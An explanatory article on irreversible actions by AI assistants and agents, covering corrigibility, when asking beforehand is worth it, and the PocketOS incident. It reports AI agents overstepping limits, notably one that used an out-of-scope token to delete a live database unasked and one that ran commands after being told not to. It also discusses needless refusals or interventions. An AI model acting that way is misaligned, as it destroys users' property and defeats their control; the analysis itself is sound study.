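# Irreversible decisions and the limits of correcting an AI assistant afterwards

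## How correcting an assistant afterwards works, and where it fails

An AI assistant is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that people direct in ordinary language. Some assistants only answer in text, while others, known as AI agents, also use tools to edit and delete files, make payments and send messages. Both kinds sometimes misread their users. In most everyday use this does little harm, because the user sees the result and objects, and the assistant then undoes or changes it. Much of the thinking in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, relies on this kind of correction.

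Correcting an assistant afterwards is a weaker safeguard when a decision is irreversible. A decision is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state on terms the user would accept, as may happen when someone wipes the only copy of a file, has an operation, commits savings or publishes a statement. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. A traveller can cancel some air tickets for a small fee but loses the whole fare on others. One remedy is for the assistant to ask a clarifying question about what the user wants before it acts. How much such questions can achieve depends on what correction afterwards was achieving, and on why people sometimes cannot say in advance what they will later wish they had chosen.

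### The correction loop

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been broken for two weeks, and she asks an assistant to write to her landlord. The assistant drafts a letter that cites the repair clause in the lease and threatens to withhold rent. She objects that it is far too hostile, since she hopes to renew the lease in spring. The assistant replaces the threat with a request for a repair date within the week. If she still dislikes the letter, she objects again and the assistant makes another revision.

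The exchange fixed the letter and brought out a fact missing from the request. The tenant may not have been thinking about her lease until the threat in the draft made her uneasy. People often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want, because reacting to a draft is easier than listing beforehand everything a good letter should avoid. Neither she nor the assistant needed a full account of her wishes at the start.

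### Why rough knowledge of the user can be enough

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition, now usually called intent alignment, concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get what the user wanted.

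A standard that permits such mistakes is useful only if something else catches them. That is the role of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to be corrected. Christiano's earlier post *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the term broadly, to include keeping people informed and helping them find and fix errors in the AI itself. Christiano argues that an assistant needs to know little to behave this way. It can predict that people want it to stop when they press the off button, or that they would rather not be lied to, without an accurate model of their preferences. Even if its picture of the user's other wishes is somewhat wrong, it can work out that the user would prefer the picture to improve, so it welcomes corrections, and each one brings it closer. Many different imperfect starting points therefore lead to the same place. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", a term from dynamical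 systems for the set of starting points from which a system settles into one end state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom.

If Christiano is right, designers only need to land somewhere in the basin and don't have to specify human values exactly before they build anything. He presents the case as informal and does not expect it to convince everyone. He also concedes that some kinds of mistake clearly lead to disaster, but claims that the probable ones need not.

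That concession matters a great deal here because the basin argument is about the assistant getting better, and an assistant can get better without undoing its past mistakes. The assistant that bought apples will buy oranges next week, and the mistake will have cost the user only a bag of apples. If it had sold the user's house because of a similar misunderstanding, it would also know better next time, but the user would still have lost the house.

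Christiano's later post *Low-stakes alignment* makes the restriction explicit. He defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over a period longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The goal is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with a fully aligned system, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. Here T is the number of decisions the AI makes, ρ is the most that any one decision can gain or lose, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the AI can learn from a result. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system goes on learning. Such a bound can be proved for a mathematically simple class of learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar, but no proof.

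The guarantee stops being useful when a single decision can lose too much. In a hypothetical case with 10,000 decisions, a delay of one, and a maximum loss of one unit per decision, it limits the total shortfall to about 100 units, ignoring constant factors, or 0.01 units per decision. If a single decision can lose 1,000 units, the limit rises to 100,000. That doesn't protect a user who has only 10,000 units at stake. Christiano was writing about retraining AI systems, where the feared outcome is loss of human control, but the reasoning also applies to one person using one assistant, where the single large loss might be a deposit or a kidney.

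### What the loop needs

Correction afterwards works under three conditions: the user notices the error, someone can restore the earlier state, and the assistant gets a further attempt.

Correction requires someone to notice the error, which is the condition people most easily take for granted. The tenant can tell that a letter is hostile, but she may not know that the clause it cites has no legal force. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano describes a modest assistant that learns its user's immediate aims without trying to work out their deepest values. It corrects errors that the user "would be able to recognize as such". Errors the user would not recognize stay in place. They can also accumulate. *Low-stakes alignment* allows that a situation could go badly wrong through a thousand small changes, none of them serious, if people do not understand what the AI is doing. Noticing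 an error too late is also of little use, as when a saver finds a mistaken pension instruction after twenty years.

After an irreversible decision, the earlier state can't be restored. Once the landlord has read the hostile letter, revising it won't change what he remembers. The tenant can apologise, and he may accept, but apologising has its own drawbacks and doesn't return her to where she began. Whether a computer file can be restored depends on what copies exist, a technical question whose answer can be an unpleasant surprise.

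A one-shot decision allows no further attempt. Someone who bids too low in a sealed auction for a house still has all their money, and their life goes on as before, but the seller will not open a second round for them. They have learned something about bidding, but too late to use it on that house. Many grave choices can be neither undone nor retried. A surgeon who removes a healthy organ, for example, cannot put it back or redo the operation properly.

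Christiano considers the extreme version of this problem in *Learning with catastrophes*, where he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He writes that ordinary machine learning typically cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. When people object only after an attempt, their correction comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

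*The limits of corrigibility*, a post written in reply to Christiano's proposals, objects to his whole approach on the grounds that strong corrigibility requires working out human values in all but a few simple examples, and that this need grows as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. This seems too pessimistic for the boiler letter, since the tenant's next remark supplies whatever the assistant failed to guess. The objection looks much stronger for a final choice, where the assistant would have to anticipate that remark. There may also be nothing definite to anticipate, since Christiano himself doubts in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* that a single notion of "what I want" lies behind many of people's larger and more distant preferences. He expected assistants to manage without one by continuing to query their users as circumstances change, but a final choice ends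 that process at whatever stage it has reached.

### Advising and carrying out

When an assistant only drafts the letter, the tenant decides whether to send it. She can put it aside for a day or throw it away, and until she sends it, any mistake in it wastes only a few minutes of her time. If an AI agent with access to her email sends the letter itself, the same misunderstanding produces the same text, but the letter takes effect before she sees it.

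A confirmation request gives the user back her last chance to check the letter before the agent sends it. The agent shows her the draft and asks for a yes or no. This is narrower than a clarifying question because it asks her only to approve one stated action, not to explain what she wants. It also depends on how well she reads the draft. If she approves it without opening it, or reads it without seeing that the threat will lose her the lease, the agent will have her permission to do something she will regret.

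Advice can still do harm when the user, rather than the assistant, acts on it. Someone who follows mistaken advice about an operation ends up in the same condition as someone whose assistant booked it. But advice gives the user time before acting to ask a friend, notice an inconsistency or have second thoughts. A user who is in a hurry, or who trusts the adviser completely, may not use that time.

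### When refusing or waiting is also final

A blanket rule that an assistant must decline irreversible acts, or put them off until the user is certain, would be a mistake. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) comes close to such a rule in some passages. It proposes training AI models whose only overriding goal is to keep a designated person, the principal, able to guide and correct them. Such a model would ask for advice when it faced an irreversible or ambiguous decision, and it would favour actions that are easy to reverse and abort. The paper sets out a research programme and illustrates it with short invented scenes, so it offers no evidence yet that a model trained this way would behave as hoped, but the scenes do show what is wrong with a blanket rule.

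In one scene in Potham and Harms, an agent finds the refrigerator door open. Doing nothing is the irreversible option, even though it looks cautious, because if the door was left open by accident, the food will spoil. If the agent closes the door and the principal wanted the food warm, the principal can warm it later. So the agent closes the door and tells the principal. In another scene, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the tins that are still good to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent put its own purpose, however kind, above the instruction. On their account, the corrigible act is to throw the food away, even though that cannot be undone.

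An assistant's readiness to be corrected can therefore conflict with avoiding irreversible actions. A principal who understands what they are asking for may want something final done, and an assistant that refuses has overruled them. Delay can overrule them just as completely. If a tenant's option to renew her lease expires on Friday and her assistant holds the signed form until Monday to ask whether she is sure, she loses the flat.

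The refrigerator example suggests a workable rule for when an assistant can't ask anyone, which is to choose an action that leaves open both of the things the user might turn out to want. Such an action often exists, but not with an expiring lease, because signing binds the tenant and not signing loses her the home. Somebody has to decide using what is known by Friday. If an assistant treats inaction as the safe default, its mistakes in such cases will predictably be failures to act.

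### Why a user may be unable to say what they will later wish

That leaves asking beforehand, while the decision is still open. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* briefly describes when an assistant should do this. Whether it asks if the user prefers apples or oranges should depend on how important the decision is to the user, how confident the assistant is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. Christiano adds that an assistant can misjudge this too, and stay silent when it should have asked. But his test assumes that the user has the answer. For a final choice, the answer that counts is the later wish, meaning what the user will wish they had chosen after the outcome, and a user may fail to state it for five reasons.

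The user may have information the agent needs but not have mentioned it. Someone who tells an agent to clear out an old project folder may know that one file in it matters and assume the agent has this information too. By asking the user, the agent can get all the missing information, as long as its question touches on the right file.

The user may also not have formed a preference yet. A person buying their first hearing aid, asked whether they care more about size or battery life, will probably give an answer, but they may be making it up on the spot from the options in the question. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while considering the options, rather than already holding it.

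A passing mood can also hide a wish the user does have. For example, an employee who has just been passed over for promotion may want to denounce the company in public. If the assistant asks whether he is sure, he may say yes and mean it, though on most other days he would have said no.

In other cases the user's answer is sincere, settled and correct at the time, but later events change it. For example, a saver locks money away for ten years and loses her job in the second year. A question beforehand might have led her to consider that possibility, but she still could not have known it would happen.

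Finally, the choice may change what the person wants. Someone who becomes a parent will judge the decision by concerns that parenthood gave them, which is why philosophers call such choices transformative.

The six cases below are ordered from wishes that a good question can bring out to wishes that do not yet exist. Deleted data comes first, because the user usually knows which files matter. Next are unfamiliar purchases, where the buyer has yet to form preferences, and public statements, where most of the harm comes from the user's mood. Then come large financial commitments and medical procedures, which both expose people to later events, and finally choices that change the person. In practice, the reasons overlap. A patient deciding about an operation may be frightened at the consultation, and may also be living a life five years later that nobody there could have foreseen.

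## What a question is worth before a final choice: a calculation

A homeowner thinks her kitchen is too dark and asks an AI agent to book someone to cut down the old walnut tree outside the window. Nobody can put a felled tree back, and a sapling would take decades to replace it. This example uses invented numbers to show how far a question beforehand could substitute for correction afterwards.

Suppose she will later endorse the felling with probability p = 0.8. If she does, she gains G = 10, in units of how much the result matters to her. If she doesn't, she will miss the tree and lose L = 60. Leaving the tree alone is worth 0. If the agent books the felling without asking, the expected value (the probability-weighted average of the outcomes) is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. Leaving the tree standing is therefore better than felling it without asking, even though she would probably be pleased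 with the felling.

Now suppose the tree grew in a large tub, and a gardener could take it away and bring it back with a loss of k = 2. A mistake would then mean a loss of 2 instead of 60, and acting without asking would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. This assumes that she always notices in time that she misses the tree. If she noticed only nine times in ten, and lost the full 60 otherwise, the value would fall to 6.44.

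### The value of one answer

With the real tree, the agent can ask her first and then do as she says. The question takes a little of her time and attention, at a cost of c = 0.5. How much it helps depends on her answer accuracy, q, the probability that her answer now matches her later wish. If she would later endorse the felling, she says yes with probability q and gains 10, while a mistaken no leaves her at 0. If she would later regret it, she says no with probability q and loses nothing, while a mistaken yes costs her 60. Asking is therefore worth

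p × q × G − (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L − c,

which with these numbers comes to 20q − 12.5. The table gives the results, along with those for a much graver loss of 600.

| What the agent does | Value if a mistake costs 60 | Value if a mistake costs 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tree standing | 0 | 0 |
| Acts without asking, and nobody can undo it | −4 | −112 |
| Acts without asking, and can undo it for 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
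| Asks, with q = 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Asks, with q = 0.9 | 5.5 | −5.3 |
| Asks, with q = 0.7 | 1.5 | −30.9 |

When her answer is certain to match her later wish, asking her first is worth almost as much as being able to undo the choice. It is worth slightly less because the question burdens her every time, while undoing would burden her only after a mistake. The value of asking falls as her answers become less accurate, and below q = 0.625 the agent should leave the tree alone without asking her.

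The accuracy required rises with the stakes. Asking and following the answer beats doing nothing only if q is greater than ((1 − p) × L + c) / (p × G + (1 − p) × L). This threshold is about 0.94 with a loss of 600, and it approaches 1 as the loss grows. High stakes are the usual reason for asking, but they also mean that an answer accurate enough for a small decision may not be accurate enough to act on. Correction doesn't depend on the accuracy of the earlier answer, because the agent can reverse the act whatever the user said beforehand.

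### Information and decisions

Decision theorists call this kind of quantity the value of information, meaning how much better a decision turns out, on average, if one learns something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, credit the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decisions and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also cites work by Dennis Lindley from 1956, and treats an agent's decision to stop and ask for clarification as a special case of the same problem. UBC Wiki, a site run by the University of British Columbia, describes the value of knowing a sports result in advance as the most a gambler would pay a fortune teller for it. A fortune teller would be worth 8 to the homeowner, since she would gain 10 in four cases out of five and could otherwise keep the tree.

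Information has value in this sense only if it could change what someone does. If the homeowner's accuracy were 0.55, the risk of regret would be too high to justify felling the tree even if she said yes. The agent would leave the tree standing whatever she said, so the question would be worth nothing.

A fact can also greatly affect the outcome without being worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent planning a blend of ingredients for sweets. A change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit, but the most profitable blend stays the same, so asking about that price cannot improve the plan. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best blend, so an agent that fails to ask about it earns less than it could have.

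Dong and colleagues built this calculation into AI agents. Their agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and considers the possible answers to each question it could ask. It estimates how much each question would improve its choice on average, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the best question if any benefit remains. In one test, the agent had to guess an animal, for a reward of 1, or diagnose an illness from records of doctor-patient conversations, for a reward of 10. The penalty per question was the same in both tasks, and the agent kept asking questions for longer when diagnosing.

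This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across the experiments. It did worse in some tests where the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty in one set of trials, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for illnesses than for animals. This is a concern because the calculation depends on those probabilities, and misdiagnosing an illness is more serious than misidentifying an animal.

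A simpler approach rewards questions for reducing uncertainty, without considering how much harm a mistake would do. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model this way to ask questions that made the user's true goal look more probable. In simulated customer-service tasks, this raised the success rate by 3.7% on average over agents without this help. The model steps in only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That works well when a failed search shows that some detail is missing, but the question would come too late for the walnut tree.

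### Asking more than once

If one answer is unreliable, the agent could ask several questions. Suppose the homeowner's accuracy is 0.7 and the agent asks her three questions about whether she would miss the tree. If her errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one question doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, the majority of her answers will be right with probability 0.784. After subtracting 0.5 per question, asking three questions is worth 2.18, compared with 1.5 for asking one.

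Her errors may well not be independent. If she has forgotten how much she likes the shade in August, she will probably forget it in all three answers. When every error comes from the same misjudgement of herself, the majority is right no more often than a single answer, so the accuracy stays at 0.7 and the two extra questions reduce the value from 1.5 to 0.5. A question that draws on a different source of information, such as where she sat on hot days last summer, would be more useful.

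Even independent answers may not be enough when the stakes are very high. With a loss of 600, three yeses in a row would raise the probability that she will endorse the felling from 0.8 to about 0.981, but felling the tree would be better than leaving it only if that probability were above 0.983.

An agent also has to ask about the right things, and the experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that current models are poor at this. They gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated employee knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. Before submitting a first plan, one model asked almost nothing, and the other three uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the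 four, asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

The same experiments allow a direct comparison between asking and correcting. Tang and colleagues scored each plan's loss from 0 (the best possible plan) to 1 (a plan that nobody could carry out, or that was at least twice as costly as necessary). When the models received every fact at the start, their average losses ranged from 0.03 to 0.26. When they had to ask, the losses on their first plans ranged from 0.60 to 0.98. After up to two rounds of rejection and revision, those losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. The models could not have made that improvement if their first plans had been final.

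These tests are harder than most conversations in one respect, because the simulated staff answered only questions about particular objects. A general question, such as whether there were any other constraints, got no useful answer, though a helpful colleague would have given one. But the tests are easier than the homeowner's case, because the staff already knew the facts and, apart from rare errors, reported them correctly. The models did badly even though q was close to 1, because they often failed to ask the question that mattered.

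### What waiting adds

The agent could also suggest leaving the tree for another summer. Suppose the homeowner loses 3 from the extra months of a dark kitchen, and by autumn she will know for certain whether she would miss the tree. She can then fell it only if she wouldn't miss it, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. If her accuracy is below 0.875, waiting is better than asking her now. Waiting is still worth 5 when the possible loss is 600, because she no longer risks felling a tree she would miss.

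Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness area when people may later learn more about the benefits of preserving it. People who preserve the land now can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which decision-makers miss if they ignore the chance to learn. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the gain from learning more before committing to an irreversible action.

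Arrow and Fisher derived this value for a decision-maker who cares only about expected value, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It can also justify waiting when acting at once looks worthwhile. If the loss from felling the tree by mistake were only 20, acting without asking would be worth 4, better than doing nothing, but waiting would be worth 5. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discussed how this idea relates to later work on business investment, where a firm may do well to postpone a project that already looks profitable.

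Waiting helps only if the user learns something from it. If there were just a 30% chance that the summer would settle the matter, and she would otherwise keep the tree, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 8 − 3 = −0.6. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. The homeowner can learn this way how often she sits in the shade, but she would have to fell the tree to learn what it is like to live without it. When people can learn something only by committing, a cancellation window, such as the law gives some buyers, can help by letting them withdraw afterwards.

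An agent can also use a question to decide whether to wait. Suppose the homeowner is sure of her answer 70% of the time, is always right when sure, and otherwise says she doesn't know. If the agent acts on her answer when she is sure and waits when she isn't, the combination is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 = 6.6, which is better than always waiting. This result depends on her recognising when she is unsure and on the agent offering "I don't know" as an answer.

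### When the agent need not ask

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule for when an agent can act safely without knowing a user's preference. The agent lists every preference the user might have, given what is already known. If an action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should take it without asking. If each preference has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask the question that distinguishes between them. If the user's requirements rule out every action, learning more about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

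In their worked example, four people are choosing one of four apartments and have agreed to take the one whose worst ranking from any resident is highest. In one version, the agent does not know whether the first resident prefers Apartment 3 or Apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the agent should choose it without asking. In another version, the agent does not know whether she prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2, and whichever she prefers wins, so it has to ask. If the group also sets limits on rent and commute and no apartment meets both, the agent should suggest raising one of them.

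Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 problems of this kind, half of which called for acting immediately. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 87.2% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 83.5%. Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 were needless interventions on problems where the model should simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude's 551. Some of these errors were due to the instructions. On a subset of the problems, Astra's score rose from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude's from 85.7% to 94.2% when the instructions described the required answer precisely and asked for supporting evidence.

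Before a final choice, a needless question is usually the less serious error. It would be a loss of 0.5 for the homeowner, while felling her tree by mistake would be a loss of 60. Needless questions can do further harm if she tires of them and answers the important one carelessly, which lowers q.

The rule ignores both probabilities and stakes, and Li and colleagues state that they do not try to weigh the general drawbacks of dialogue. The homeowner might later prefer either felling the tree or keeping it, so an agent following the rule would always ask. That would be excessive if there were a 99.9% chance that she would endorse the felling and a mistake meant a loss of 60. Acting at once would then be worth 9.93, while asking would be worth only 9.49, even if the answer were perfectly accurate. With a loss of 600, acting at once would be worth 9.39, so asking would be slightly better. The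 rule also assumes that the answer will settle the matter, which is true in the benchmark because the missing preference is already part of the problem.

### What the calculation leaves out

An agent will rarely know q. To measure it, someone would have to record what people said before a choice, wait for the outcome, and ask them again. Most people who face a particular final choice can supply only one such comparison, and it comes too late to help them. Research on how well people predict their own feelings gives averages for groups, which may be a poor guide to one homeowner and one tree. The agent built by Dong and colleagues uses a language model to predict how each kind of user would reply, so it could also trust an answer too much or too little.

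A single figure for accuracy can also mislead. Suppose the homeowner agrees to whatever her assistant proposes. She will later endorse the felling in 80% of cases, so her yes will match her later wish 80% of the time, and the formula with q = 0.8 gives the question a value of 3.5. Its true value is −4.5, because the assistant does what it would have done without asking and has also taken up her time. The formula assumes that people who will regret the choice answer as accurately as those who won't. For a final choice, the assistant most needs to know how often the people who will regret it say no.

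A harder problem is that the homeowner's later wish may not be fixed when the agent asks. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) addresses part of this by valuing the environment when future preferences are uncertain, and finds that such uncertainty can be a powerful reason for conserving it. The same approach could apply to the homeowner if someone could estimate the probability of each of her future wishes independently of her choice. But her choice may shape the wish. She may come to love the light if she fells the tree, or the shade if she keeps it, and be equally glad of her decision in both cases. Either answer would then match her later wish, and q would give the agent no reason to prefer one.

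## Deleted data: the PocketOS loss and tests of whether agents ask first

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's live database without asking first. A clarifying question before deleting data should be among the most useful an agent can ask, because the answer is usually easy to give. A business owner knows the company will still need its customer records next month and would say so at once if asked, whereas the homeowner with the walnut tree may not know what she will want next summer.

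### What happened at PocketOS

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, which rents out computing and storage over the internet. When the data was deleted, Crane was using Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. His *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X the next day, gives the fullest account of the deletion.

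The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers can test changes safely. It found a credential that didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he didn't know it also allowed deletions.

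The agent then sent a command to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The volume held PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers were using. Neither the agent nor Railway asked anyone to confirm, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume, and he quotes a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could find was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

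Railway did have a more recent copy. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps extra backups at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. He says the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

Reports of the incident disagree about when it happened and how much PocketOS lost. Crane wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of April 23. That makes it Friday, April 24, the date that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday, the day of Crane's post.

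Railway recovered PocketOS's database after the company had been without its recent records for roughly two days. Leib quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane thanks God for the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Those details reflect the situation when Crane wrote his earlier post, when he had been waiting 30 hours and Railway had not yet recovered the data.

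Abdelwahab, whose employer had an interest in saying so, said the customer got back "all their data." Crane confirmed that the data was back, and his word is good evidence because he had been attacking Railway in public and had contacted lawyers. Most likely, PocketOS lost its records for a weekend and then recovered them, apparently in full.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this reply as a written confession, and much of the press coverage did the same.

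The agent may have guessed, as it said, but its reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model answers questions about its own conduct as it answers any others, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation included a disastrous command, a set of safety rules and the owner's request for an explanation. An apology that said which rules the command had broken was likely, whatever had led the agent to send the command.

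The rule quoted in the agent's reply forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent had deleted storage through Railway's API, which the quoted wording doesn't mention. A sensible person would extend the rule to cover that, as the agent did in its reply, but it is unknown whether the agent connected the rule with the command beforehand. There is firmer support for Crane's own conclusion that written instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems receiving its commands have to enforce the limits.

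### What the question would have had to mention

If the agent had asked Crane whether it could delete the volume holding his live customer database, he would have said no. His answer accuracy was practically 1, because he didn't have to predict his feelings or imagine an unfamiliar future. The possible loss was enormous, and answering would have taken him a few seconds. The calculation used for the walnut tree therefore favors asking by a wide margin.

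Even if the agent had asked first, the wording of its request would have mattered. Suppose it had mistaken the volume for staging storage and asked, "May I delete the staging volume to fix the credential error?" Crane might reasonably have said yes, approving the loss of his own database because the agent had stated its mistake as fact. A user can catch an error like this only if the request includes information that doesn't come from the agent's beliefs. A warning from Railway that names the service using the volume, as Crane suggests, would provide that information.

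People make the same mistake without AI. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer deleted one with the same API command, and it turned out to hold the production data. The customer would have honestly answered yes to "Are you sure you want to delete this volume?" because they did want to delete a volume. Showing what each volume contained, or when a program had last written to it, would have been far more useful.

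Asking first also doesn't help if the agent ignores the answer. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" without being asked. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Crane was retelling the case in an angry post, but he adds that a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent.

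### When the owner confirms and is still wrong

In an invented case, an agent does everything right and its user still loses a file she later needs. A freelance translator asks the agent to clear out the folders of clients she no longer works for. The agent lists 340 files with their names and dates, and asks whether she needs any of them. She reads the whole list, keeps two contracts and approves deleting the rest. Fourteen months later, a former client accuses her of mistranslating a clause. The client's own lawyer had changed the wording, but the only proof was a marked-up draft that she had told the agent to delete.

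The translator knew what was in her folders and answered carefully, but she was wrong about which file would matter because the dispute had not happened yet. If the agent had asked a better question, such as whether she might need any of the files to settle a complaint or a tax query, she might have kept all her correspondence with clients. She still couldn't have known that this draft would be the important one.

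A copy would have protected her better than any question, because she wouldn't have had to predict anything. But the copy has to last long enough. Railway's *Backups* documentation page states that the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. These would help someone who noticed a missing file within the week, and probably someone who noticed within two months, but they would not have helped the translator.

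An agent also can't keep everything for ever. The translator might be clearing the folders because her contracts require her to destroy confidential documents when a job ends. She would then want the deletion to be final, and an assistant that kept an archive without telling her would put her in breach of those contracts. Asking helps here too, because she knows whether she wants the files destroyed or just out of the way, and the agent can't tell from the request.

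### Why it is hard to know what can be undone

An agent can ask before every irreversible action only if it can recognise which actions are irreversible. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions into four kinds: those that change nothing in the world, those that can be exactly reversed, those that a later step can acceptably make up for, and those that can't be remedied. They argue that an agent's past actions limit how far it can adapt when its user changes their mind. For example, better planning can't unsend an email. This limit follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful in practice because it means that better tools can reduce the problem, while better reasoning after the event can't.

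Examples from Zhai and colleagues show why it is difficult to sort actions into reversible and irreversible. Creating a file counts as reversible because someone can delete it again, while deleting unique data without a backup counts as irreversible. The delete command looks the same in both cases. Their experiments used simulated tools that already carried the correct label, so the agents never had to work it out themselves.

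*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action based on what recovery requires, and suggests a rule for when an agent may act alone in each.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back a complete record of the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
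| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has already approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The deletion looked like R4 to Crane on that Saturday, but it was closer to R3 because a copy existed that only Railway's staff could restore. Railway's staff could also misjudge whether a deletion was reversible. When another customer, antjanlaban, asked for help, an employee replied that the same command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, as the documentation said. Less than two weeks later, Railway reversed such a deletion for PocketOS. The earlier customer's data may also have been in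 a disaster backup, but Railway's system eventually closed the thread for inactivity.

Whether an action can be undone may also change while the command stays the same, so what an agent has correctly learned about a command can become outdated. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, a grace period its website already offered.

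### When undoing causes its own damage

Even when a copy exists, restoring it can do harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that an agent had edited. In some trials, another person edited the file before anyone tried to reverse the agent's change. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole file, worked perfectly when nobody had edited the file since, but erased the other person's work every time when somebody had.

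A more careful method compared the original file, the agent's version and the current version. If the other person had changed a different paragraph, this method removed the agent's edit and kept the newer work. If that person and the agent had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged, with both the newer work and the agent's mistake still in it. Someone would then have to decide which words to keep.

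The same thing happened with databases. An agent created a table, and a user later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the new row. A check that compared only the before and after states would have passed.

In tests with Git, the experimenters had the agent save a version of some code, then had a contributor save another on top of it. The standard command for undoing the latest version removed the contributor's version from the history instead of the agent's. The mistake could be repaired because the contributor's file was still on the disk.

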